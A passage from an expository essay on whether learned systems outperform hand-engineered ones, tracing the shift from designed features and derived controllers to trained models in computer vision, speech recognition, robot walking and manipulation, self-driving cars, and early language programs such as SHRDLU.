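The winner of the 2010 ImageNet contest used SIFT with another designed feature and had an error of 28.2%. The 2011 winner also used designed features and reached 25.8%. In 2012, AlexNet's error was 15.3% with extra ImageNet pictures and 16.4% with only the contest's data. The other five teams that year had errors between 26.2% and 34.5%, so the best designed features had made no visible progress since 2011, although the categories changed slightly between contests.

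AlexNet also won the task of drawing a box around the object, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0% for the next team. Russakovsky and colleagues considered AlexNet's method for placing boxes weaker than its rivals', which suggests that it won because of its features.

The runner-up was only partly hand-engineered. Even its middle stage was partly fitted to data, because it used *Fisher vectors*, which summarise how the local features in one picture differ from the typical mix in the training pictures. The contest also depended on an unusually large number of hand-made labels. An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and about 22,000 pictures, probably far too few to train 60 million weights from scratch. The 2012 result shows that learned features win when labelled data and computing power are plentiful, but it doesn't show what happens when they are scarce.

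By 2014, almost every team had switched to convolutional networks, and the lowest error rate was 6.7%. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a trained person's error rate is about 5%. The 2015 winner's was 3.57%, and the organisers retired the classification task after the 2017 winner reached 2.25%.

### Removing more of the built-in structure

Convolutional networks still have some human knowledge about pictures built in, because they process a picture by sliding small grids over it. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of this knowledge in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their *vision transformer* cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 squares. In each layer, every square collects information from all the others, and the network calculates from the squares' contents how much to take from each. It can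 therefore relate opposite corners of the picture in its first layer. The network even has to learn during training which squares are neighbours. The designers still chose the size of the squares and applied the same weights to each.

Vision transformers needed more training data. When trained on only the contest's pictures, about 1.2 million, the first ones were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. They caught up after pretraining on much larger collections, up to the 300 million labelled images in Google's private JFT dataset. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) note in *DINOv3* that other researchers needed substantial effort to match the original results without JFT. To some extent, then, a prior and data can replace each other. The importance of neighbouring pixels is built into a convolutional network, whereas a transformer has to learn it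 from examples.

*Self-supervised* training removes the labels. DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, trains two copies of a transformer, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The training program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each picture, and the student is trained to give one crop roughly the same output as the teacher gives a different crop of the same picture. A crop of a dog's ear and a crop of the whole dog have little in common pixel by pixel, so the student has to compute something that both crops indicate. The outputs would also match if both copies gave every picture the same output, so the loss includes a term that spreads the outputs out.

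Researchers test what such a network has learned by freezing its weights and training a small classifier on its outputs. DINOv3 scored 88.4% on ImageNet this way (counting only the top guess), against 89.3% for the best network pretrained on pictures with captions. Siméoni and colleagues also trained a detector with 100 million weights on top of the frozen network to find and box every object in a scene. It scored 66.1 on the standard measure, against 66.0 for a system whose developers had retrained all of its 2 billion weights.

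V-JEPA 2 applies self-supervised training to video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hid parts of each clip and trained the network to fill them in. The network predicts features of the hidden parts instead of their pixels:

```
loss = | P(E(visible parts), positions of hidden parts) − E′(whole clip) |
```

*E* is the network that computes the features, *P* is a second network that makes the prediction, and *E′* is a running average of *E*. The loss counts only the hidden positions. Because the target consists of features, the network can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact place of every leaf on a tree. After training on more than a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 scored 44% higher than the previous best at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next.

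Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, compared its successor with both earlier models. All the networks were frozen.

| Task | DINOv3 | V-JEPA 2 | V-JEPA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph (ImageNet, % correct) | 88.1 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| Naming an action that depends on motion (Something-Something v2, % correct) | 71.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| Marking which pixels belong to what (ADE20K, overlap with the right answer, %) | 54.8 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
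| Estimating distance (NYUv2, typical error, lower is better) | 0.309 | 0.642 | 0.307 |

The network trained on still pictures is best with objects and outlines, and the ones trained on video are best with motion. V-JEPA 2 did badly on outlines because its loss did not cover the visible parts of each clip, so it was not trained to describe them accurately. When Mur-Labadia and colleagues extended the loss to the visible parts in a smaller model, the outline score rose from 22.2 to 33.8, but accuracy on actions fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. They recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy by applying the loss at several layers instead of only the last.

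### The same steps in hearing

Speech recognition took a similar route. Early systems used rules from phonetics. An engineer might write a rule that a vowel with strong resonances at certain frequencies is an "ee", and a pronunciation dictionary would then turn strings of such sounds, or *phonemes*, into words. The rules were fragile because the sound of a phoneme varies with the speaker and with the sounds around it.

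From the 1970s, researchers increasingly used *hidden Markov models*, a change that Sutton counted among his examples of the bitter lesson. Such a model treats speech as a walk through a series of states, each a piece of a phoneme, and each state produces various sounds with certain probabilities. Training sets the probabilities from recordings. To recognise a sentence, the program looks for the words that maximise:

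```
P(sounds | words) × P(words)
```

The second factor favours likely word sequences, so it ranks "recognise speech" above "wreck a nice beach". People still supplied the phonemes, the dictionary and the features of the sound. Around 2010, neural networks began to take over estimating the sound probabilities, but the rest of the structure stayed the same.

End-to-end systems removed the phonemes and the dictionary. In one common method, the network outputs a letter or a blank for each fraction of a second of audio. Merging repeats and then deleting blanks turns "cc-aa-t" into "cat". Training adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the correct text, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins. In 2015, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 used largely the same design for English and Mandarin, which would have needed separate dictionaries and phoneme lists.

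Even so, some hand engineering can survive in systems called end-to-end. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, but its input is a chart of energy in frequency bands that people spaced to match human hearing. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 (2020) instead starts from the raw sound wave. It learned first from 53,000 hours of recordings without transcripts, then from only ten minutes of transcribed speech. With help from a separate language model, it achieved a word error rate below 5% on a standard test of clearly read English.

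### What people still supply

Designers now put some of their knowledge into *augmentations*, changes that a training program makes to its examples. If the program randomly varies the brightness of a photograph and requires the same output each time, the network learns to ignore brightness. SIFT's designer got a similar result by arithmetic. In both cases a person decided that brightness should not matter. Such a decision can be wrong for a particular job. Random colour changes would be a poor choice for a network that has to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

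Choosing the data matters even more. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. An automatic procedure grouped them by similarity and sampled evenly from the groups, which left 1.7 billion. The team added images that resembled those in existing research datasets, and some of the datasets themselves. In shorter training runs, using this mixture instead of the raw pool raised ImageNet accuracy only from 84.8% to 87.2%, but it raised accuracy in identifying plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0% and the score for finding pictures of the same Paris landmark from 63.3 to 85.9.

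These choices also make the training data more like the test data. ImageNet pictures, without their labels, filled a tenth of DINOv3's training batches. Assran and colleagues tuned the proportions of their video sources by hand. Something-Something v2, the source of the action test in the table above, provided only 168 of their more than one million hours of video but 5.6% of the training samples. They also selected YouTube clips that resembled four datasets, including Something-Something v2 and the kitchen videos. They excluded the test clips themselves, but a good score on those tests is still less surprising than it would be for a network trained on arbitrary video, such as recordings from cameras worn by small children.

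People also watch the training and repair it. After about 200,000 steps, DINOv3's accuracy at naming objects kept rising while its ability to outline them got worse. The team traced this to the features of individual patches, which had become too alike across unrelated parts of a picture. They added another loss:

```
loss = ‖ X Xᵀ − G Gᵀ ‖²
```

Each row of *X* holds the current features of one patch, and each row of *G* holds that patch's features from an earlier copy of the network, saved before the decline. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives the similarity between every pair of patches. The loss therefore keeps these similarities close to their earlier values but lets the features themselves change.

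Brooks's point that human ingenuity has moved to other parts of the system holds up well here. But the DINOv3 team did this work once for a network that serves dozens of tasks, whereas the weights of the HOG pedestrian detector were useful only for detecting pedestrians.

### Whether learned features transfer better

Learned features support the case for generality only if they are useful for tasks beyond the one they were trained on. Designed features set a fairly high standard for this. SIFT, designed to match points between photographs, later helped win an object recognition contest. It needs no training data, so it works about as well on a new kind of picture as on any other.

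The closest comparisons between designed and learned features date from the years when both were in use. At first, neither was clearly better. In the 2013 ImageNet contest, the University of Amsterdam won the task of drawing a box around every object, with a score of 22.6. Its system relied mainly on designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the results. A fully convolutional system from New York University scored 19.4, even with outside training data.

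Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley then took a network that had learned to name ImageNet objects and trained it a little further on the much smaller PASCAL VOC collection. On the 2010 version of the task of drawing boxes around objects, it scored 53.7%. A system that considered the same candidate regions but described them with designed features scored 35.1%, and a popular detector based on HOG scored 33.4%. This is strong evidence for learned features because the first two systems used the same regions and the network had acquired most of its features on a different task. By 2014, a convolutional network had raised the best score on the ImageNet version to 43.9%.

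More recent studies mostly compare learned features with each other, but they cover a wider range of tasks. On a large 2021 test of plant and animal species, DINOv3's frozen features scored 89.8%, against 87.0% for the next best model its developers tested. On the 2018 version, a network pretrained on pictures with captions did slightly better than DINOv3 (86.6% against 85.6%). DINOv3 also led at matching artworks and historical street scenes. It was not designed for medical scans, but *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) cites a system that adds a small trained component to the frozen network and outlines structures in several types of medical image, with the best results at the time. Learned features have transferred much better than designed ones for recognising what is in a picture.

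Classifiers built on learned features still lose accuracy when images differ from the training data. One trained on DINOv3's features with ImageNet photographs scored 88.4% on ImageNet, but 79.0% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions and places, and 71.3% on sketches. In eye surgery videos, *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) found that DINOv3's features identified the stage of the operation better on average than those of a standard network trained with labels. V-JEPA 2, which unlike DINOv3 was trained on video, did less well, possibly because surgery looks so different from its training clips.

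Changes of viewpoint are a problem for both designed and learned features. SIFT matched more than half of its points correctly when a flat surface tilted by up to 50 degrees, but it tolerated much smaller changes of viewpoint with solid objects. *PoseBench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that large pretrained networks represent the surfaces in a single picture well, but their features for the same point become inconsistent when the viewpoint changes a lot. The Decoder reported in *Meta's latest model highlights the challenge AI faces in long-term planning* that V-JEPA 2 is also sensitive to camera position.

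How well features transfer also depends heavily on the training task. Google's SigLIP 2, which learned from pictures with captions, scored 89.1% on ImageNet, slightly above DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues then used both networks' features to locate objects without any labels. They found the right place in 20.5% of pictures with SigLIP 2's features and in 66.1% with DINOv3's. SigLIP 2 scored 25.1 and DINOv3 60.7 at finding other photographs of the same Oxford landmark. Both networks are fully learned, but their ImageNet scores did not predict which would do better at either task.

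## Movement: from derived controllers to trained policies

A walking robot's mistakes change the situation it faces next, whereas an image classifier that mistakes a wolf for a Samoyed still gets the same next picture. If the robot's foot lands a few centimetres too far forward, its whole body moves differently, and the controller has perhaps half a second to correct the motion. A *policy* is the rule a machine uses to choose its actions from what it senses. For decades engineers derived walking policies from the laws of mechanics, but many robots now learn them by practising in a simulator.

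### Walking by calculation

A humanoid can have 30 or more joints, and for a long time planning with the exact equations for all of them was too slow to do while the robot walked. Engineered controllers therefore start from a much simpler model, in which a single mass moves at a constant height on a massless leg.

The second ingredient is a balance condition. The floor can push on a foot but can't pull on it, so the foot starts to tip if the push would have to act outside the sole. The *zero-moment point* is the place where the push must act to keep the foot from rotating. For the simplified body, in the forward direction, it is:

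```
p = x − (h / g) × a
```

Here *x* is the position of the mass, *h* its height, *a* its acceleration, and *g* the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². Suppose a robot stands on one foot with its mass 0.8 m up and 5 cm in front of the ankle, and the sole reaches from 10 cm behind the ankle to 15 cm in front. If the mass accelerates forward at 1 m/s², *p* is 3 cm behind the ankle, which is still under the sole, so the robot is safe. At 2 m/s², *p* would be 11 cm behind the ankle, past the heel, and the robot would tip backwards.

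An optimizer then plans the next second or two of movement. Given a series of footsteps, it looks for a smooth motion at the right speed that never breaks the balance condition:

```
minimise    Σ (speed − wanted speed)² + 0.001 × Σ (change in acceleration)²
subject to  heel < p < toe at every moment
```

The controller then calculates the forces that the feet must apply to the floor to produce this motion. These forces must stay within the limits of friction, so a foot that carries 500 newtons on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 can push sideways with at most 300 newtons. The controller uses the geometry of the legs to convert the forces into a torque for each joint. It carries out only the first few milliseconds of the plan before it makes a new one.

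Finally, a feedback loop at each joint corrects small errors, often about 1,000 times a second:

```
torque = planned torque + K × (planned angle − measured angle)
                        + D × (planned speed − measured speed)
```

If the knee is 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) behind the plan and *K* is 200, the loop adds 10 newton-metres. An engineer tunes *K* and *D* by hand.

None of this needs training data, and the formula for *p* applies on flat ground to any two-legged robot that roughly resembles the simplified body. So hand-engineered knowledge can be quite general when it is knowledge of physics, but it fails when its assumptions don't hold. The formula doesn't help when gravel shifts under the foot or the robot is lying on its back, so an engineer has to write a separate program for each such case.

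### Walking by practice

Training a learned controller begins with a simulator, a program that calculates how a virtual robot moves when its motors turn. The controller, called a policy, is a small neural network. It receives the joint angles, the tilt of the body and a commanded speed, and typically outputs a target angle for every joint 50 times a second. At first the targets are random and the robot falls over.

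*Reinforcement learning* improves the policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward that people write. The following reward is made up, but its terms are typical for a four-legged robot with 12 joints:

```
reward =  1.0    × exp(−(v* − v)² / 0.25)      follow the commanded speed
        − 2.0    × (vertical speed)²           do not bounce
        − 0.0001 × Σ torque²                   do not strain the motors
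        − 0.1    × Σ (a − previous a)²         do not jerk
```

| Part of the reward | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The choice of these four terms and their form | People |
| The weights 1.0, 2.0, 0.0001 and 0.1, and the tolerance 0.25 | People |
| The commanded speed *v\** | People set a range, and the program draws from it at random |
| The actual speed *v*, the vertical speed and the torques | The simulator, whose physics people wrote |
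| The actions *a* | The policy, which training sets |

If the command is 1 m/s and the robot trots at 0.8 m/s, the first term is 0.85. With torques of 10 newton-metres at each joint and a little bouncing and jerking, the penalties come to about 0.19, which leaves a reward of 0.66. A robot that stands still with torques of 5 newton-metres scores about −0.01, so trotting gets the higher reward. But if the torque weight were ten times larger, trotting would score −0.42 and standing still −0.28, and the robot would learn to stand still. Designers often go through many versions of a reward before the robot moves the way they want.

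Thousands of copies of the virtual robot practise at once. After each action, the program compares the total reward that followed, *G*, with the total that a second network had predicted, *V*, and changes the policy's weights θ:

```
change in θ = step × (G − V) × ∇ log π(a | s)
```

The last factor is the direction that makes action *a* more probable in situation *s*. If the prediction was 10 and the robot got 12, the action becomes more likely. If the robot got 7, the action becomes less likely.

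A policy trained this way may exploit quirks of the simulator and fail on a real robot. Engineers therefore use *domain randomization*, giving each virtual robot slightly different masses, friction and motor delays. The policy has to work for all of them, and the real robot ideally falls within the same range of variation. The engineers then copy the finished network onto the robot, usually without further training.

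Learned controllers still rely on laws of mechanics that people wrote down. An engineered controller uses these laws while the robot walks, whereas a learned one trains on experience that a simulator generates from them. The advantage is that the simulator can also produce falls, slippery floors and other situations for which nobody has derived a controller.

### From a robot dog to a robot hand

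A series of experiments at ETH Zurich with ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a dog, did much to establish the method. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues found the robot's motors, which contain springs, hard to describe with equations, so they trained a small network on recordings from the real motors and built it into the simulator. With a policy trained in that simulator, ANYmal ran at 1.5 m/s, a quarter faster than with earlier controllers. The same procedure with a different reward produced a policy that got the robot back on its feet after a fall.

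In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues turned to walking on rough ground. They first trained a teacher policy with information available only in simulation, such as the exact shape and friction of the ground. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions using only recent readings from the robot's joint and motion sensors. The simulator contained only rigid ground, yet the real robot crossed mud, snow, vegetation and running water. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues added a terrain map built from the robot's sensors, and the policy learned to rely on the map less when it conflicted with readings from the legs. With this policy, ANYmal completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggests for people.

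This is good evidence for the argument from learning to generality, or at least for its third step, that one training procedure can produce several skills. Mud is also a stronger test of generalization than a new photograph of a dog, because the training included nothing like mud. But the team wrote a new reward for getting up, and the policies could only move about.

In 2019, OpenAI used the procedure to train a policy to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with one human-like robot hand. The training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The program automatically widened the range of random physics whenever the policy was doing well, so the team did not have to choose the range by hand. The real hand also coped with wearing a rubber glove and being prodded with a toy giraffe. It solved the cube in 60% of attempts from moderate scrambles, but only 20% from the hardest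 ones. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and sensors inside the cube measured how far each had turned. Marcus criticised the title of OpenAI's announcement, "Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand", because the solving had not been learned.

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is one of the few direct comparisons of learned and scripted movement. A DeepMind team taught a miniature humanoid individual skills, then trained it in simulated one-on-one matches. Compared with the scripted controllers, the robot walked 181% faster, kicked the ball 34% faster, and took 63% less time to stand up. It also learned to block shots and to adapt its tactics in ways the team judged impractical to design by hand. The figures compare a new policy with particular scripts for a cheap robot, so they don't show how well a determined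 team of engineers could have done.

Learned control has since reached full-sized humanoids. In June 2026, Atlas, a robot from Boston Dynamics, a company long known for controllers based on mechanics, performed a trick soccer kick. According to Tech Times' *Boston Dynamics Atlas Nails Ghost Rabona for World Cup* (2026), the company recorded a person performing the kick, adapted the movements to the robot's body, and used reinforcement learning to fit about a year of practice into a day. A humanoid controller from Georgia Tech is closer to the ANYmal work. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Faster, Cheaper Way to Teach a Humanoid Robot to Walk* reports that the controller worked even on surfaces left out of its training, which surprised the student who led the project.

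In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks wrote that most humanoids still balanced using calculations based on some version of the zero-moment point. He added that large companies seemed to have put reinforcement learning on top, but acknowledged that they say little about what they do.

### Learning from an operator's hands

Walking is well suited to training in simulation because the ground is fairly easy to simulate and speed is easy to reward. Folding a shirt is harder to learn this way because cloth is difficult to simulate and it is not obvious how to write a formula for "neatly folded". Most robots that handle objects therefore learn from demonstrations.

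In *teleoperation*, a person moves a pair of matching arms or a hand-held controller, and the robot copies the movements. A computer records the camera images, the joint angles and the operator's commands many times a second. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, describes operators repeating a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. A network then learns to produce the operator's commands from the images, a method called *imitation learning*.

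A *vision-language-action model* combines these recordings with pretraining. Developers start with a network trained on pictures and text from the web, so it can already find "the green bin" in an image. They add an output for movements and continue training on the robot data. The model takes camera images, joint angles and an instruction in words as input, and outputs a short sequence of movements.

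Suppose half the operators pass a mug on the left and half on the right. A network trained to minimise the squared difference from the demonstrations would learn the average and drive the hand straight into the mug. Physical Intelligence's π models avoid this with *flow matching*. Training mixes a demonstrated movement *A* with random noise *N*, and the network learns which way leads from the noise to the movement:

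```
mixture = t × A + (1 − t) × N          t between 0 and 1
loss    = ‖ network(mixture, t, images, instruction) − (A − N) ‖²
```

If a joint's demonstrated angle is 1.0 and the noise is 0.2, the mixture at *t* = 0.5 is 0.6 and the correct direction is +0.8. When the robot acts, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the network's directions in about ten small steps. Most starting noise values lead to the left or right of the mug, and very few lead to the middle.

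The first of these models, π0 (2024), learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data covering 68 tasks, and output 50 successive movements at a time. For π0.5 (2025), the company collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes and combined it with much more data from other sources. The model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in. Later in 2025, π\*0.6 added reinforcement learning on real robots, using operators' corrections and a network that estimates how close the robot is to finishing. This more than doubled the number of completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks. A robot running π\*0.6 made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The company's April 2026 paper on π0.7 has "emergent capabilities" in its title.

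Google DeepMind's robot models use a similar division between understanding and movement. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the first in March of that year and said that many everyday tasks needed fine motor skills "still too difficult for robots". Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026 and can move a whole humanoid, including its legs. In one demonstration, a robot given a single instruction to put a watering can into a bin on the bottom shelf walked, picked up the can, bent down and placed it. According to figures collected in The Next Web's *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026), the system unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time, but tied a rubbish bag only 44% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag 40%. A smaller version could adapt to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training, a kind of generality that engineered controllers,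 with their hand-tuned joint loops and hand-measured body models, do not offer.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 came out in November. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it raised the success rate for closing a toolbox lid from 0% to 93%, for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table from 29% to 75%, and for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. In Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them in the order the assembly line needed, with 96% success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The number of trials matters because a robot that succeeded 24 times out of 25 could easily have a true success rate as low as 80%, while 960 successes out of 1,000 would rule that out.

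A third company, Skild AI, has tried to avoid new training for each task. Its S1 model is shown one video of a person doing a job, then attempts the job without any change to its weights. 量子位's *硅谷今日最热具身模型！不用后训练，看一遍就学会* (2026) reports that S1 succeeded in 66% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for a version given instructions in words, and that ordinary further training needed about 380 demonstrations of a task to match S1. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, offers a plausible reason for the gap between video and verbal instructions. "Put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or how the jars should stand, whereas a demonstration shows both.

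The S1 result, if it holds up, is more relevant to general intelligence than a better score on folding, because the makers did not have to foresee the task. But the evidence is thin. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* points out that the 66% comes from an unreleased internal test without trial counts or an outside system for comparison.

### The long argument about driving

The longest-running dispute over how much of a controller to train as one piece is about driving. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a van directly from a low-resolution camera image. But the teams that won the US government's robot car races in 2005 and 2007 built their software from separate modules, and most of the industry did the same.

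In a modular self-driving car, the perception software produces a list of objects, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, 3 metres to the right, walking at 1.2 m/s". A second module predicts where each object will go. A planner then scores possible paths with a formula that penalises things such as closeness to objects and hard braking, and chooses the path with the lowest total penalty. If the car brakes for no reason, engineers can check the list to find out which module was wrong. But the planner can use only what is on the list. If the list doesn't record whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone, the planner treats a distracted pedestrian like any other.

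An end-to-end network has no such list between camera and steering wheel, so training can use any helpful detail in the image. Tesla switched to this design for city streets in early 2024. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that a single network takes in the camera video, the route and the car's own motion, and outputs steering and acceleration. He argued that nobody can write down all the small judgments involved in driving, such as whether to drive through a puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane. The network can also output a 3D picture of the scene, which helps engineers find out what went wrong.

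Waymo, Google's sister company, has kept more structure. In the design it described in December 2025, one part of a large model combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, and another, based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A third part predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. The parts pass learned features to one another, so engineers can train them together. The parts also pass explicit descriptions of objects and road markings. Separate software checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

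Waymo and Tesla now both use systems that have learned most of the driving and can do nothing else. The companies differ in how much they check these systems and what they leave visible to engineers. When Brooks wrote in 2025, Waymo's cars ran with nobody in the driver's seat and people monitoring them remotely, while Tesla's robotaxis still had a safety operator in the front passenger seat. Waymo's lead doesn't show that modular designs are safer, because Waymo also uses more kinds of sensors and started its taxi service years earlier.

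### Vedder's forecast and Brooks's doubts

The robot-learning researcher Kyle Vedder thinks robots that handle objects will follow the path of language models. His *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* divides that path into two main stages. The models first learned to imitate enormous amounts of text. Imitation rewards plausible guesses, which left them confidently wrong in many cases, so laboratories added reinforcement learning, which scores whole attempts by their result. Vedder places robots somewhere in the first stage. They have no equivalent of the internet to imitate, and people cannot keep correcting every robot at every new task until it is reliable. He has "a high degree of confidence" that robots' second stage will take place in conventional simulators built to match real scenes.

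Brooks denies that movement can be learned in the way that speech, images and language were. Extending his reply to Sutton, he argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all depended on carefully engineered ways of presenting the data, such as frequency bands for sound and common word fragments for text. People had already learned from telephones, cameras and writing which parts of these signals matter. They have no similar experience with touch, which they have never recorded, transmitted or replayed, and most humanoid companies train on video or on teleoperation with very crude touch data.

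To show how much depends on touch, Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A human hand has around 17,000 sensors for light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks also doubts that robots should learn a policy, which maps what the robot currently senses to what it does. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

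The match experiment supports Brooks's argument less than it seems to. The woman did light the match, and she had learned how when she could still feel her fingers. A reader of Brooks's post objected that losing a sense one has relied on is different from learning without it. Another mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that this woman's dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody can pick the right object out of an unseen pocket without touch. He is surely right about the pocket, but how many jobs depend on touch in the same way is an empirical question, which researchers have begun to answer with robots.

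*HuGe* (2026) lists connector insertion, the assembly of small parts and coffee preparation among the tasks robot arms had learned by October 2026. In *CLIFT* (2026), a Gemini model controls a Unitree G1 humanoid using two head cameras, the joint positions and the tilt and height of the body, with no touch input. Brooks had told one reader that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period," which was too strong for some precise tasks.

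But he was writing about human dexterity, and there the results are closer to his view than to his critics'. Gemini Robotics 2 scored lowest on tying and sealing plastic bags, in which a person relies heavily on the fingertips. Missing touch may be the cause, although thin plastic is also hard to see and demonstrations may be scarce. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises "human-level dexterity", but a 52% success rate at sweeping up rubbish is far below what a person would achieve. Some researchers are acting on Brooks's diagnosis. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), for example, cites a vision-language-action model with feedback from touch. Brooks also predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, and a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz does not refute that.

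For Vedder, the best evidence is Skild's soccer experiment of September 2026, which closely follows his recipe. Skild's model, S1, had already learned from human videos, teleoperation and other data. It then played soccer in a simulator against recent versions of itself for the equivalent of 140 years, and the company transferred the policy to a humanoid that played against a person. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) reports that the model's only objective was to score, and that dribbling past defenders, shielding the ball and tackling emerged because they helped it do so.

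S1 resembles AlphaZero in learning through self-play, but people supplied more than the objective. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that before the matches began, S1 went through drills in kicking and in dribbling at different speeds and in different directions. Each drill had its own reward and used a human movement as a reference. S1 then learned tactics through self-play, but its basic movements came partly from people. Soccer also suits simulation, because a ball on a flat floor behaves predictably and a goal is easy to detect. Vedder's forecast requires training in simulation to work for zips, cloth and plastic bags too. π\*0.6 got its gains from reinforcement learning on real robots, which supports his claim that imitation is not enough but not his choice of simulators.

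His other evidence is that a general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can control robots on basic tasks without robot-specific adaptation, after pretraining that included first-person video and teleoperation data. Other general models control robots by writing programs for them, so the robots again run code like the kind engineers wrote by hand.

### What people still write

A humanoid with a vision-language-action model is a stack of controllers, and learning has taken over the stack from the top. The setup in *CLIFT*, together with the usual arrangement of the lower levels, looks like this:

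| Level | What it outputs | How people made it |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model | Angles for arms and hands, walking speed and direction, in bursts of 1.6 seconds | Training on demonstrations |
| Whole-body controller | Targets for every joint, many times a second | Reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a hand-written reward |
| Joint loops | Motor torque, about 1,000 times a second | Hand-written formula with hand-tuned constants |
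| Limits and emergency stop | A cap on torque, speed and angle, or no power at all | Hand-written rules |

People also designed the stack itself. In *CLIFT*, they had the model command each finger joint but only a speed and a direction for the legs. This makes learning easier but prevents the model from learning leg movements such as kicking a door shut.

The joint loop is still used because it is short, fast, good enough and the same for every task. Replacing it with a network would increase the learned share of the system without giving the robot any new skills, which counts against the progress form of the criterion.

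Safety limits remain for another reason. A policy that has behaved well in a million simulated falls may still fail in the next one, whereas a cap on motor torque holds whatever the network outputs. Even with a cap, a large robot is not safe to stand beside. Brooks calculates that a humanoid twice as tall needs about eight times as much energy to move in the same way, and a fall can transfer that energy to anyone nearby. He advises people to stay 3 metres away from any full-sized walking robot.

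## Language: from written grammars to trained models

Programmers can write a cap on motor torque in one line of code because it doesn't depend on what the robot is doing. Rules for the meaning of sentences are much harder to write, since almost anything a listener knows can affect what a sentence means. Programmers first tried to write that knowledge down. One of the most admired attempts was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT around 1970.

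### A grammar written as programs

SHRDLU held typed conversations about toy blocks on a table, which a simulated robot hand could move. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, explains how the parts worked together. Suppose somebody types "Pick up the green one":

1. The program looks up each word in a dictionary of about 200 words. A table lists "pick up" as a single verb.
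2. The grammar is itself a set of programs, one for each type of phrase. The clause program finds a verb at the start, treats the sentence as a command, and calls the noun-phrase program to deal with "the green one".
3. The dictionary entry for "one" contains a small program that looks back through the conversation. If the person has just mentioned pyramids, "the green one" is the green pyramid.
4. A reasoning program finds that pyramid in the scene and plans the hand's movements, using facts about blocks that Winograd wrote.

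The grammar programs checked the meaning of each phrase as soon as they found it. Winograd's example is "He gave the boy plants to water". Grammar alone would allow "boy plants" as a phrase, like "house plants", but a parser that checks meaning rejects it immediately because it makes no sense. The parser finds other mistakes later. In "Was the typewriter sitting on the cake?", it first takes everything after "was" as the subject and then has no words left for the rest of the sentence. A hand-written instruction makes it shorten the subject and try again.

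All this took a lot of programming. Even the word "thank" had its own program, which checked whether the next word was "you" and replied "YOU'RE WELCOME". The grammar and the rules of meaning took up about 22,500 words of computer memory, and the dictionary and the knowledge of blocks took up another 16,500.

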